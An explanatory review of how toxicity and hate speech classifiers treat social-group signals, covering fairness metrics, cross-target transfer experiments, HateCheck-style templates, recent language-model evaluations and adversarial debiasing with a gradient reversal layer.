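# Group-specific and group-invariant language patterns in toxicity detection

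## Toxicity classifiers, social groups and the two training choices

A toxicity classifier is a model that labels a text as toxic (abusive, hateful or demeaning) or not toxic. Social media companies and news sites use these models to hide comments, remove them or send them to a human moderator. A lot of toxic language attacks people as members of a social group, such as women, Muslims or gay men, so developers have to decide how a classifier should treat signs of group membership in a text. They can train the model to ignore those signs and rely only on patterns that hold across groups, or they can train it on patterns specific to each group, such as a slur used against only one minority. Both kinds of classifier will miss some abuse and flag some harmless posts, but they will make different mistakes.

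### From labelled posts to a decision

Training a toxicity classifier requires many posts that people have already labelled. For *Same Same, But Different*, Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023) used 48,588 comments about women or men from the public dataset Civil Comments, of which about 15 percent were toxic. A label may start as a rating. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked people to score posts from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic) and counted anything above 3 as toxic.

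An encoder, usually a language model already trained on a lot of other text, turns each post into a representation, a long list of numbers. Gupta and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small encoder from 2019. They left it unchanged and trained a few layers on top of it to convert the representation into a score between 0 and 1. The training algorithm compares each score with the human label, adjusts the layers slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this many times. The classifier flags every post that scores above a threshold, such as 0.5.

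A miss is a toxic post that the classifier fails to flag, and a false alarm is a harmless post that it flags. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the classifier catches. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms. A lower threshold catches more toxic posts but also flags more harmless ones.

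Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because toxic posts are rare. In the Civil Comments data, a model that never flagged anything would classify about 85 percent of posts correctly. The four models that Gupta and colleagues compared all reached about 86 percent accuracy, yet they differed widely in how many toxic posts they caught.

### Author, target and annotator

Take an invented post: "dese women can't drive." Three people's groups can matter to what a classifier does with it.

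The spelling "dese" is a clue to the post's author. *Neural User Factor Adaptation for Text Classification* (Huang and Paul, 2019) gives it as an example of a form more common among social media users in the southern United States than elsewhere in the country. The word "women" names the target group, the people the post is about. The annotator decides whether the post is labeled toxic in the training data, and so affects the label but not the wording.

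Authors and targets are harmed by different errors. If a classifier treats "dese" as a sign of toxicity, southerners will have harmless posts removed. If it gives too little weight to what people say about women, insults to women will stay up. A complaint that a classifier "is biased against Black users" could therefore mean that it flags harmless posts by Black authors, or that it misses attacks on Black people. Checking the first claim requires data on who wrote each post, and checking the second requires data on whom each post is about. Many disputes in this field fail to distinguish the two claims, perhaps because people often write about their own group, so the author and target belong to the same group.

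The annotator's group also matters a good deal, but the direction of its effect varies. Suvarna and colleagues collected six ratings for each post, half from members of the target group and half from outsiders. The two groups disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often, except for posts about Asian people, where they tended to see less harm than Asian annotators did. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed about 136,000 labels and compared 1,950 pairings of an annotator trait with a target trait. In 900 pairings, annotators with the trait labelled the posts significantly differently from annotators without it. Results differed significantly in 16 of the 29 comparisons that involved people judging hate against their own group. Members saw more hate than outsiders in ten of those and less in six.

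Outsiders are more sensitive to toxicity than members of the target group in one dataset, and slightly less sensitive in the other. The material may explain part of this, since ModelCitizens consists of machine-generated posts while Giorgi and colleagues used real ones from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The disagreement affects every recall figure, because recall is calculated over toxic posts, and which posts count as toxic depends on whose ratings the researchers accept. Suvarna and colleagues treat the target group's ratings as the truth, while Giorgi and colleagues decline to name a correct label and only compare groups of annotators with each other.

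### Counting errors group by group

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 posts about each of two groups, A and B. The counts below are invented. The last column shows the same posts about group B after moderators raise the threshold for that group.

| | Group A, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 120 | 70 | 60 |
| Toxic, missed | 80 | 30 | 40 |
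| Harmless, flagged | 40 | 90 | 45 |
| Harmless, left alone | 760 | 810 | 855 |
| Share of all posts flagged | 16% | 16% | 10.5% |
| Recall | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The base rate is the share of a group's posts that are toxic. It is 20 percent for A (200 of 1,000) and 10 percent for B. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags, which is 60 percent for A (120 of 200). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, which is 5 percent for A (40 of 800).

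Three fairness measures use these quantities. In them, Ŷ = 1 means the classifier flags a post, Y = 1 means the post is toxic, and G is the group.

- Demographic parity requires equal flagging rates, whatever the true labels: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity requires equal recall: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Equalized odds requires equal recall and, in addition, equal false-alarm rates, so the same equation must also hold for Y = 0.

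With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the classifier in the table satisfies demographic parity because it flags 160 posts in each group. However, it reaches parity by flagging harmless posts about B at twice the rate of harmless posts about A. Among other objections to demographic parity, Hardt and colleagues point out that the percentages can match even when decisions are sound in one group and careless in the other. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, likewise gives examples in which parity holds but the outcome for an individual is blatantly unfair. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect classifier. Here, a classifier that made no mistakes would fail the test because it would flag 20 percent of the posts about A and 10 percent of those about B.

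Raising the threshold for B to 0.6 gives both groups a recall of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. This satisfies equalized odds but breaks demographic parity. If *b* is a group's base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the classifier flags a share *br* + (1 − *b*)*f* of that group's posts. When both groups have the same *r* and *f*, their flagging rates differ by the gap in base rates times (*r* − *f*), which here is 0.10 × 0.55, or 5.5 percentage points. If base rates differ, this gap closes only when *r* equals *f*, but then the classifier flags toxic and harmless posts equally often and is useless for detecting toxicity.

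This adjustment is standard. Hardt and colleagues show that setting a separate threshold for each group can always achieve equal opportunity, while equalized odds may also require randomizing some decisions. In both cases, the system needs the group label when it makes each decision.

They had loans and college admissions in mind, where a positive decision is good for the person who receives it. In moderation, a flag protects the target if the post is abusive but hurts the author if the post is harmless. Equal opportunity is therefore a natural measure for target groups, which is how Gupta and colleagues use it. Author groups have more reason to care about false alarms.

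Hardt and colleagues call these measures "oblivious" because they use only the counts of labels, decisions and groups, not the words that led to a decision. A classifier could satisfy equalized odds and still miss every post containing a particular slur against group B, provided it caught enough other abuse of B to keep detection rates equal across groups.

### When the same features predict differently

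Differential subgroup validity means that the same features predict the label better in some groups than in others. A slur against one minority is an extreme case, because it is a strong sign of toxicity in posts about that minority and rarely appears in other posts. Differential validity is distinct from unequal base rates. Group A in the table receives twice as much abuse as group B, but the same words could still predict abuse equally well in both groups. Gupta and colleagues argue that when validity differs, a model trained on all groups' posts together will mostly learn the relationships that fit the largest group.

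They take the idea from research on employment tests, citing a 1979 review by John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Ronda Hunter. In that field, "validity" is the correlation between a test score and later performance, and researchers worried that it might be lower for Black workers than for White workers. A US National Academies chapter, *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, reports such a gap for a government aptitude test. Across 72 studies, the correlation between test scores and job performance (mostly measured by supervisors' ratings) averaged .12 for Black employees and .19 for nonminority employees.

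The 1979 review is an odd source for the idea because it concluded that such gaps turned up no more often than expected by chance, according to Roth, Le and colleagues (2014) in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*. A 2011 meta-analysis reopened the question, finding average correlations in employment of .19 for White and .16 for Black test takers. Roth and colleagues then argued that the gaps could be an artefact of selection. Employers see later performance only for the people they hire, and a single cutoff score leaves a narrower spread of scores in the group with the lower average. That narrower spread reduces the correlation even if the test works equally well for all applicants. Their simulations could reproduce the gaps in employment and education this way, but not the larger gaps in military data. However, *The Role of Range Restriction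 and Criterion Contamination in Assessing Differential Validity* (2013) corrected for this kind of selection using SAT scores and college grades from more than 140,000 students, and found that the gaps grew.

The psychologists' disagreement suggests that sampling needs some care, though it can't show whether abusive language differs between target groups. People also choose which posts go into a dataset, and an uneven selection could make a word look more or less informative for one group than it really is.

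### Why deleting the group label is not enough

Hardt and colleagues consider deleting group membership from the data an ineffective way to keep it out of a decision, because other features encode the same information. They call this approach "fairness through unawareness". In Civil Comments, for example, it would mean dropping the column that records the gender of the people each comment is about. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, make the same point about any model whose inputs exclude the group but include features that correlate with it.

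The invented post shows this for target groups, since it still contains the word "women" after the column is removed. Also masking that word would leave "can't drive", a stereotype that many readers would still connect with women.

Texts also carry signs of their authors' social groups, though these are harder to spot. Huang and Paul trained simple classifiers to predict an author's gender, age bracket, country and US region from word sequences in tweets and online reviews. The predictions were significantly better than chance. The researchers had inferred the true groups from profile photos and stated locations, not from the texts, so the result was not circular. The link between text and group was stronger in the larger datasets. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) tested software that guesses who wrote a text. When the experimenters removed the real author from the candidates, the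 software tended to pick someone who shared that author's demographic traits.

### The dispute

If the text itself reveals the group, a developer has to either counteract this or use it. Gupta and colleagues want to use it, so they give each target group its own branch of the network to help the model recognize demeaning terms that people direct at only one minority. They contrast this with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network, the adversary, tries to recover the group from the representation, and training penalizes the main model whenever the adversary succeeds. Their example is Huang and Paul, who combine a text classifier with such an adversary so that the classifier learns patterns that carry over between groups. Both teams start from the observation that language varies between groups, but only Gupta and colleagues want the classifier to learn that variation.

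The two approaches are only partly comparable, because Huang and Paul group texts by author and Gupta and colleagues group them by target. Huang and Paul also did not work on toxicity. Their classifiers identified tweets by people who had had a flu shot and sorted reviews into positive and negative. In principle, one model could ignore "dese" while making full use of "women". The two aims conflict when developers try to hide the target group itself, or when the same word is a clue to both author and target, as a slur can be when members of the insulted group use it among themselves.

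## How abusive language changes with the group it targets

The more abusive language differs between target groups, the more a classifier can gain from group-specific patterns. Most research on this question deals with hate speech, the part of toxic language that attacks people for belonging to a protected group. Researchers have started from very different assumptions about how much hate speech varies with its target. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for hate speech detection using a data augmentation approach* (2022) describes it as using "a completely different vocabulary" for different target groups. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a test from sentences such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which work with any group's name in the slot.

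### Training on one target and testing on another

One way to measure the difference is to train a classifier on hate against one group and test it on hate against another. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* for ten targets: women, men, Black people, white people, Asian people, Latinx people, Jews, Christians, LGBTQ+ people, and Muslims and Arabs, whom they treated as one group because hateful posts often conflate the two.

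They wanted the results to reflect the target rather than the website a post came from or the instructions its annotators followed. So they drew each group's hateful posts in equal numbers from the same four English datasets, which cover news comments, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and some far-right sites. A group qualified if this gave at least 900 hateful posts, and where a dataset had too few, they repeated its posts up to twice. They added harmless posts until hateful posts made up 30 percent of each corpus, and set aside 40 percent of each corpus for testing. Then they trained DistilBERT, the small encoder that Gupta and colleagues also used, five times on each corpus and averaged the scores.

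Those scores are F1 scores for the hateful class. F1 combines recall (*r*) with precision (*p*), the share of flagged posts that are hateful: F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), here multiplied by 100. F1 is low if either recall or precision is low. It was often above 70 when the training and test posts attacked the same group, but often fell below 40 when they attacked different groups. A classifier that flagged every post in these corpora would score higher, at 46.

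Part of the drop may come from how Yoder and colleagues chose the harmless posts, which either had no target group marked or were about the same group as the hateful posts. In the corpus on women, every hateful post was about women, but many harmless posts may not have been. A classifier could therefore do fairly well on that corpus by treating any mention of women as a sign of hate, which would be of little use for detecting attacks on Jews. The experiment can't separate the effect of this shortcut from real differences in how people insult the two groups.

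Other studies from the same period also found gaps between targets. *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups* (Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary training biased models towards the target groups they had seen. Adapting the models to the new groups raised F1 by a relative 5.8 to 10.7 percent, far too little to close a gap as large as the one Yoder and colleagues measured. Adversarial methods for unseen targets also exist, such as the one in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, 2021) reported accuracy 37 percent lower for hate against Black women, a group with few labelled examples, and 12 percent lower for hate against immigrants, which has a distinct style.

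*Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, also from 2022, reports contrary evidence from a larger experiment, which used 100,000 English tweets spread evenly over five "domains" of hate. Classifiers trained on other domains reached, on average, 96 percent of the performance of classifiers trained on the domain being tested. The domains are broad topics, such as sports, so each probably mixes attacks on several groups. All the posts also came from one platform and one annotation project, and no domain was short of data. Still, the 96 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that every target has its own vocabulary.

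### Demographic category and social power

To see which groups resemble each other, Yoder and colleagues then reduced the full grid of cross-target scores to a two-dimensional map, where groups are close together if their classifiers perform similarly. The groups fell into three clusters: religion, race and ethnicity, and gender and sexuality.

To check this, they pooled the posts by category and repeated the transfer test. F1 again dropped when classifiers were tested on a category they weren't trained on, sometimes by almost half. Classifiers trained on racial or religious hate did especially badly on hate about gender and sexuality. Transfer between race and religion was better, perhaps because attackers blur the two, for example by treating Jews as both a religious group and a race.

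Yoder and colleagues considered whether hateful language varies with a group's social power rather than its demographic category. The philosopher Judith Butler and the linguist Robin Lakoff have argued that hate speech against powerful groups differs from hate speech against marginalized ones, since only the latter recalls a history of violence and oppression. If the wording differed as well, classifiers trained on one kind should perform badly on the other. Yoder and colleagues sorted the targets into dominant groups (such as white people, men and Christians) and marginalized groups, and found that classifiers lost less performance between these two than between demographic categories, particularly when trained on hate speech against marginalized groups.

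This comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion. Both pooled corpora contain racial, religious and gendered hate, so a classifier trained on one corpus is trained on all three kinds before it is tested on the other. The map is better evidence, because white people, men and Christians did not form a clear cluster on it.

In a further experiment, they removed hate against dominant groups from seven datasets, keeping each dataset's size and share of hate constant. If such posts were just noise, classifiers should improve without them. Classifiers improved significantly on two datasets. But removing hate against a comparison set of other groups, matched for how often they appeared, also improved results on two datasets and worsened them on a third. So there is little reason to expect that removing hate against dominant groups will improve a classifier, whatever one thinks of its moral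 weight.

### Words that mark hate against one group

To see what the classifiers might be picking up, Yoder and colleagues looked for the words most characteristic of hate against each target. They used SAGE (Sparse Additive Generative Model), which compares word frequencies in one part of a collection with those in the whole. It models the probability of a word *w* in posts about group *g* as

P(*w* | *g*) ∝ exp(*m*<sub>*w*</sub> + *η*<sub>*g,w*</sub>),

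where *m* is the logarithm of the word's overall frequency and *η* is the group's deviation from it. Fitting the model pushes most deviations to zero, so that only clearly distinctive words keep a large one. The researchers ran it on the 3,000 most frequent words and listed the top ten for each group.

Most entries in the lists are neutral or derogatory names for the groups. A neutral name such as "Mexican" shows whom a post is about but is not abusive. The more informative entries fall into four kinds.

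| Kind | Examples from the lists | Target | Usable against other groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs | Mock-Chinese syllables; a slur derived from a food | Asian people; Latinx people | Rarely |
| Stereotypes | "terrorist", "bomb" | Muslims and Arabs | Often |
| Historical allusions | "gas", "oven" | Jews | Rarely |
| Current controversies | "bathroom"; "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) | LGBTQ+ people; Black people | Rarely |

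A slur usually names its target, so it makes little sense when aimed at anyone else. Historical allusions are tied to one group in a less visible way. The ordinary word "oven" becomes a threat in a post about Jews because of the Holocaust. A classifier trained only on hate against women would have no examples from which to learn this meaning. Terms drawn from controversies are just as specific to one group and will probably become outdated faster. "Bathroom" is on the list because of disputes over which toilets transgender people may use, and a classifier trained before those disputes could not have learned the connection.

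The words in a stereotype may be tied to a group by their meaning or only by habit, and the difference matters for detection. People mostly apply "terrorists" to Muslims, but calling any group terrorists is derogatory. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a model should recognize such expressions whatever the target. A classifier should therefore not learn that this kind of insult belongs to one group, though it does need to learn this for "oven".

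The lists also complicate the division into dominant and marginalized groups. The top words for white people include "redneck" and "trash", which are aimed at poor white people, and an insult for white women in relationships with Black men. Some other entries look like noise, such as "movies" and "negative" in the list for men, which comes from one of the smallest corpora.

SAGE finds only words that set one group apart, so it can't show how much language the groups have in common. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) give some idea of the overlap in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract stereotypes from hateful sentences about seven groups. Among the most frequent phrases, "burden" appeared for disabled people, immigrants, Black people and trans people, "unnatural" for gay and trans people, and comparisons to a cancer for Muslims and Black people.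 "Terrible drivers" appeared only for women. An earlier model, GPT-3.5, had generated the sentences, so the overlap partly reflects that model's tendencies, and real posts may be more varied.

### Sentences that fit any group

HateCheck tests abusive language that is shared across target groups. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases covering 29 abilities that a hate speech classifier should have. Most cases come from templates. The researchers filled templates such as "[IDENTITY] are disgusting" and "We should get rid of [IDENTITY] once and for all" with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Other templates have a slot for a slur. The test cases also include harmless contrasts, such as reclaimed slurs.

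Some classifiers' accuracy on the template sentences depended heavily on which group was named, which would not happen if they had learned what makes the sentences hateful. After training on one Twitter dataset, BERT, a 2018 encoder, correctly classified 35 percent of the sentences about women and 69 to 74 percent of those about each of the other six groups. After training on a different Twitter dataset, BERT did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37 percent. Perspective, Google's commercial tool, classified about 80 percent of the sentences correctly for every group.

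The sentences were identical except for the group named, so these gaps must come from what the model learned about each group's name from its training data, not from differences in abusive vocabulary. Some of the failure in the transfer tests probably has the same cause. If so, more balanced data could fix that part without any group-specific modeling.

Three of the four classifiers missed slurs more often than plain statements of hate. Perspective and the two BERT models caught 89 to 99 percent of sentences like "I hate [IDENTITY]", but only 41 to 66 percent of sentences like "You are just a [SLUR] to me". The fourth, a commercial tool called SiftNinja, caught 8 percent of the plain statements and half of the sentences with slurs. This is consistent with a model that relies heavily on a list of bad words, though the test can't confirm it.

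Templates make the comparison between groups fair by leaving out most of what is specific to each group. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding hate that is specific to particular targets, such as misogynistic tropes. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), the source of the sentences that Jin and colleagues analysed, partly does this. HateCheck uses the template "I hate [IDENTITY]", whereas GPT-HateCheck includes "Trans people are sick and need help, not acceptance", which would be an unusual claim to make about immigrants.

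### Larger and newer models

DistilBERT and BERT are tiny by current standards, and a larger model might already have learned from its general training that "oven" can be an antisemitic threat. No one seems to have repeated Yoder and colleagues' experiment with a large language model, but three later studies are relevant.

Calabrese and colleagues tested whether a model still recognizes the same threats when the target and context change. They trained the language model Gemma-2-9B to find threats in real posts. Its F1 score was 74 on similar posts and 57 on synthetic posts that combined the same threats with many targets and contexts. Most of its errors were threats it failed to detect. For example, it detected "should be shot" in a post attacking lesbians but not in one about Indigenous Australians, though the second post also differed by reporting what "some people believe". A model trained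 on the synthetic posts lost only about three points when tested on the real ones, which suggests that training on expressions paired with many targets helps.

Synthetic training posts did not help much on a harder benchmark, which included unfamiliar targets, such as veterans and Pacific Islanders, and sometimes unfamiliar insults. Models trained only on real posts scored 46 to 47, and replacing three quarters of those posts with synthetic ones raised the score to between 49 and 50. About a quarter of the benchmark's labels were wrong in a manual check, which ruled out a perfect score, but the models still scored well below what the labels allowed.

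Jin and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on the GPT-HateCheck sentences. Increasing the model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters raised average recall from 86 to 92 percent but barely changed the gap between the best and worst groups. Recall across groups ranged from 76 to 97 percent in the small model and from 79 to 99 percent in the large one, which still missed about a fifth of the hate against immigrants.

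The most recent evidence comes from *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight language models on posts from Yoder and colleagues' collection without training them on the task. It used 666 hateful and 666 harmless posts for each of ten targets. The table gives each model's lowest and highest AUC, the probability that it scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.50.

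| Model | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 0.48 (Black people) | 0.56 (LGBTQ+ people) | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.54 (Black people) | 0.64 (LGBTQ+ people) | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.58 (women) | 0.74 (LGBTQ+ people) | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.60 (women) | 0.75 (Christians) | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.54 (Black people) | 0.68 (LGBTQ+ people) | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.56 (Black people, women) | 0.67 (Christians) | 0.11 |
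| Qwen 3, 14B | 0.60 (women) | 0.75 (LGBTQ+ people) | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 0.59 (women) | 0.77 (LGBTQ+ people) | 0.18 |

Larger models mostly detected hate better for every target, but the gap between targets did not shrink. If anything, it grew, although the smallest Gemma model was so close to guessing that its scores could hardly differ between targets. Some of the gap may come from the labels, since annotators could find it harder to agree on what counts as hate against women. These were open models from 2025, prompted without examples, and much larger models might behave differently.

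### Corpus size, definitions and language

The corpora that Yoder and colleagues built differ greatly in size, with 27,960 training posts in the one on women and 1,816 in the one on Christians. A classifier might do badly on other targets simply because its training corpus was small. The researchers doubt that size had much influence, because classifiers trained on small corpora still did well on other targets in the same demographic category. This makes the clusters more credible, but the exact size of each drop in performance remains uncertain.

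Definitions of hate also vary between datasets. Yoder and colleagues counted a Civil Comments post as hateful if its toxicity score was at least 0.5, and a HateXplain post if at least one annotator called it hate. Drawing equally from each dataset spreads this inconsistency evenly across the targets but doesn't remove it. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues, in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, note that annotation guidelines can differ even between datasets on the same topic. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, argue that classifiers often learn one dataset's definition and then lose accuracy on others. So if a classifier is less accurate on a dataset that covers different targets, the change in targets may not be the cause.

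Nearly all of this work is in English. Yoder and colleagues found only one non-English dataset that labelled targets without restricting them to a few groups. HateCheck now has a multilingual version with 36,582 cases in ten languages, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trains classifiers in each of 14 languages and tests them on the others, but it measures transfer between languages, not between targets. The word lists will probably generalize least, since the stereotypes and controversies in them come largely from North America and Europe.

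## How adversarial training hides a group from the classifier

Ordinary training strengthens the influence of any word that helps predict the label, whether the word is an insult, the name of a group or a regional spelling. It does nothing to remove signs of a social group from the representation. Adversarial debiasing discourages these signs by penalizing the encoder whenever the adversary predicts the group from the representation.

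Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) introduced the technique in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* to help a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another. In one test, they trained it on labelled reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and used it on another, such as kitchen appliances, without labelling any more reviews. They expected it to work better on the second kind if the representation didn't reveal which kind of product a review was about. Accuracy rose for nine of twelve pairs of products, though the average gain over all twelve was only 0.2 percentage points. Gains on some image tasks were far larger.

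*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) applied the method to social groups instead of product types, hiding gender in census data and race in hospital records. Researchers still use the method. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to the text encoder RoBERTa, and *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses it to hide gender from a model that scores biographies for hiring.

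### Three networks and one loss

The label classifier uses the encoder's representation of a post to predict whether the post is toxic, and the adversary uses the same representation to predict the group. Training therefore requires group labels as well as toxicity labels, but a small sample of group labels can be enough. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) saw clear effects on census data with group labels for 500 people, 1.5 percent of their training set.

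Each prediction has a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If the classifier gives a toxic post a 90 percent chance of being toxic, the loss is 0.11. At 50 percent it is 0.69, and at 10 percent it is 2.30.

Adversarial training combines the two losses:

L = L<sub>label</sub> − λ L<sub>group</sub>

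The encoder and the label classifier are trained to minimize L, while the adversary is trained to maximize it. L subtracts the adversary's loss, so the adversary increases L by getting better at predicting the group. The encoder can reduce L by helping the classifier or by making the adversary's predictions worse. The weight λ (lambda) determines how much worsening the adversary's predictions counts.

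Networks learn through gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight increased, and training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. If μ is the step size, the three updates are:

- label classifier: *w* ← *w* − μ ∂L<sub>label</sub>/∂*w*
- adversary: *w* ← *w* − μ ∂L<sub>group</sub>/∂*w*
- encoder: *w* ← *w* − μ (∂L<sub>label</sub>/∂*w* − λ ∂L<sub>group</sub>/∂*w*)

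Only the encoder's update is unusual. To implement it in standard software, Ganin and colleagues placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradients that pass back from the adversary to the encoder. In many later versions, it also multiplies those gradients by λ. With this layer, one ordinary training step can update all three networks. Papers that use the layer often write the combined loss with a plus sign because the layer already does the subtraction.

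After training, developers discard the adversary. The finished classifier can make decisions without group labels, whereas applying the separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed requires them.

### One training step

Suppose the training data contain the invented post "dese women can't drive", labelled toxic, and the adversary is trained to predict the author's region, which is the South. The encoder turns the post into a representation, from which the classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6 (a loss of 0.51) and the adversary gives "South" a probability of 0.8 (a loss of 0.22). Each then adjusts its own weights to reduce its loss.

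The encoder receives gradients from both. One of its weights controls how strongly "dese" shows up in the representation, and another does the same for "can't drive". The gradients below are invented, and the last three columns give the change in each weight as a multiple of μ.

| Weight for | Gradient of label loss | Gradient of group loss | Change at λ = 0 | Change at λ = 0.4 | Change at λ = 1 |
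|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dese" | −0.20 | −0.50 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.30 |
| "can't drive" | −0.60 | −0.05 | +0.60 | +0.58 | +0.55 |

Both label gradients are negative, so strengthening either feature would help the classifier, and without the adversary the encoder would strengthen both. The gradient for "dese" might be negative because annotators labelled too many southern posts as toxic. At λ = 1, the encoder weakens "dese", which reveals the region but is weak evidence of toxicity, and still strengthens "can't drive". The encoder weakens a feature when λ exceeds the ratio of its label gradient to its group gradient, which is 0.4 for "dese" and 12 for "can't drive".

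A developer hiding the author's region would want this. If the adversary predicts the target group instead, a slur used against only one minority could have a large gradient for both losses, say −0.80 each. The encoder would start to weaken the slur's signal once λ passed 1, even though the slur is excellent evidence of abuse.

In principle, an encoder could avoid that outcome by converting the slurs against every group into a single "slur" feature that is equally common in all groups and so doesn't reveal the group. The loss permits this solution, but training may not find it, especially for a slur with few examples. The gradients also change at every step as the classifier and adversary learn, so the table shows only the direction of one step.

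### What happens as λ grows

When λ = 0, the adversary has no influence on the encoder, so training produces an ordinary classifier. As λ rises, the encoder first discards features that reveal the group but hardly help predict the label, and then features that help more. If the encoder were trained only to hide the group, it could produce the same representation for every post, as Edwards and Storkey point out. Neither the adversary nor the classifier could then do better than guessing.

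Developers choose λ by trial and error. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised it during training according to

λ = 2/(1 + e<sup>−10*p*</sup>) − 1,

where *p* is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The adversary's early predictions are mostly noise, so a large λ at the start would push the encoder in arbitrary directions. The adversary itself learned at full strength throughout.

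A λ as small as 0.001 can be enough. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) used that value in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* to hide the gender, age and location of Trustpilot reviewers. The model's F1 score for predicting star ratings was about 40 with or without the adversaries. With all three adversaries, their accuracy fell from 53 to 28 percent for location (guessing would give 20), from 67 to 62.5 percent for gender (guessing would give 62) and from 65 to 62 percent for age (guessing would give 58). In a second task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, accuracy improved, perhaps because the adversaries kept the model from overfitting a very small dataset. Values of λ aren't comparable between studies, because the size of the gradients depends on the networks and the data.

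Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, show what a developer gives up by raising λ. In one task, they classified the sentiment of tweets in African American English or standard American English, with dialect as the hidden group. They scored fairness as 100 minus a measure of the gaps in recall between groups. For each method, they picked the fairest model that lost no more than 5 percent of accuracy on a development set, then repeated this with a 10 percent limit.

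| Model | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 72.3 | 61.2 |
| Adversary, up to 5% loss allowed | 68.1 | 92.9 |
| Adversary, up to 10% loss allowed | 62.5 | 93.2 |

The first step produced nearly all of the improvement in fairness. The second lowered accuracy by another 5.6 points and barely improved fairness. Training was also unstable. Across five runs, the adversarial models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. FairBatch, which changes how often each group and class appears in training instead of using an adversary, reached 74.2 percent accuracy and a fairness score of 90.5 on the same tweets. Adversarial training is therefore not always the best choice, even for a developer who wants equal recall.

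### What the adversary gets to see

The fairness measure that adversarial training promotes depends on what information the adversary receives. In the earlier example, a perfect classifier would flag 200 posts about group A and 100 about group B, so an adversary that predicts "A" for every flagged post would be right two times out of three. Training would penalize the perfect classifier for this. An adversary that receives only the classifier's output therefore pushes it towards demographic parity. When base rates differ, demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable, and Zhao and Gordon prove a lower bound on them.

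If the adversary is also given each post's true label, the perfect classifier's flags add no information, and the penalty disappears. The adversary can then predict the group better than it could from the labels alone only if the classifier's error rates differ between the two groups, which equalized odds rules out. A third option is to train the adversary on only one class of posts, either toxic or non-toxic.

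| Adversary's information | Fairness measure | What the output may still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All posts, without true labels | Demographic parity | Nothing about the group |
| All posts, with true labels | Equalized odds | What the label alone implies about the group |
| Toxic posts only | Equal opportunity (equal recall) | The group of a harmless post |
| Harmless posts only | Equal false-alarm rates | The group of a toxic post |

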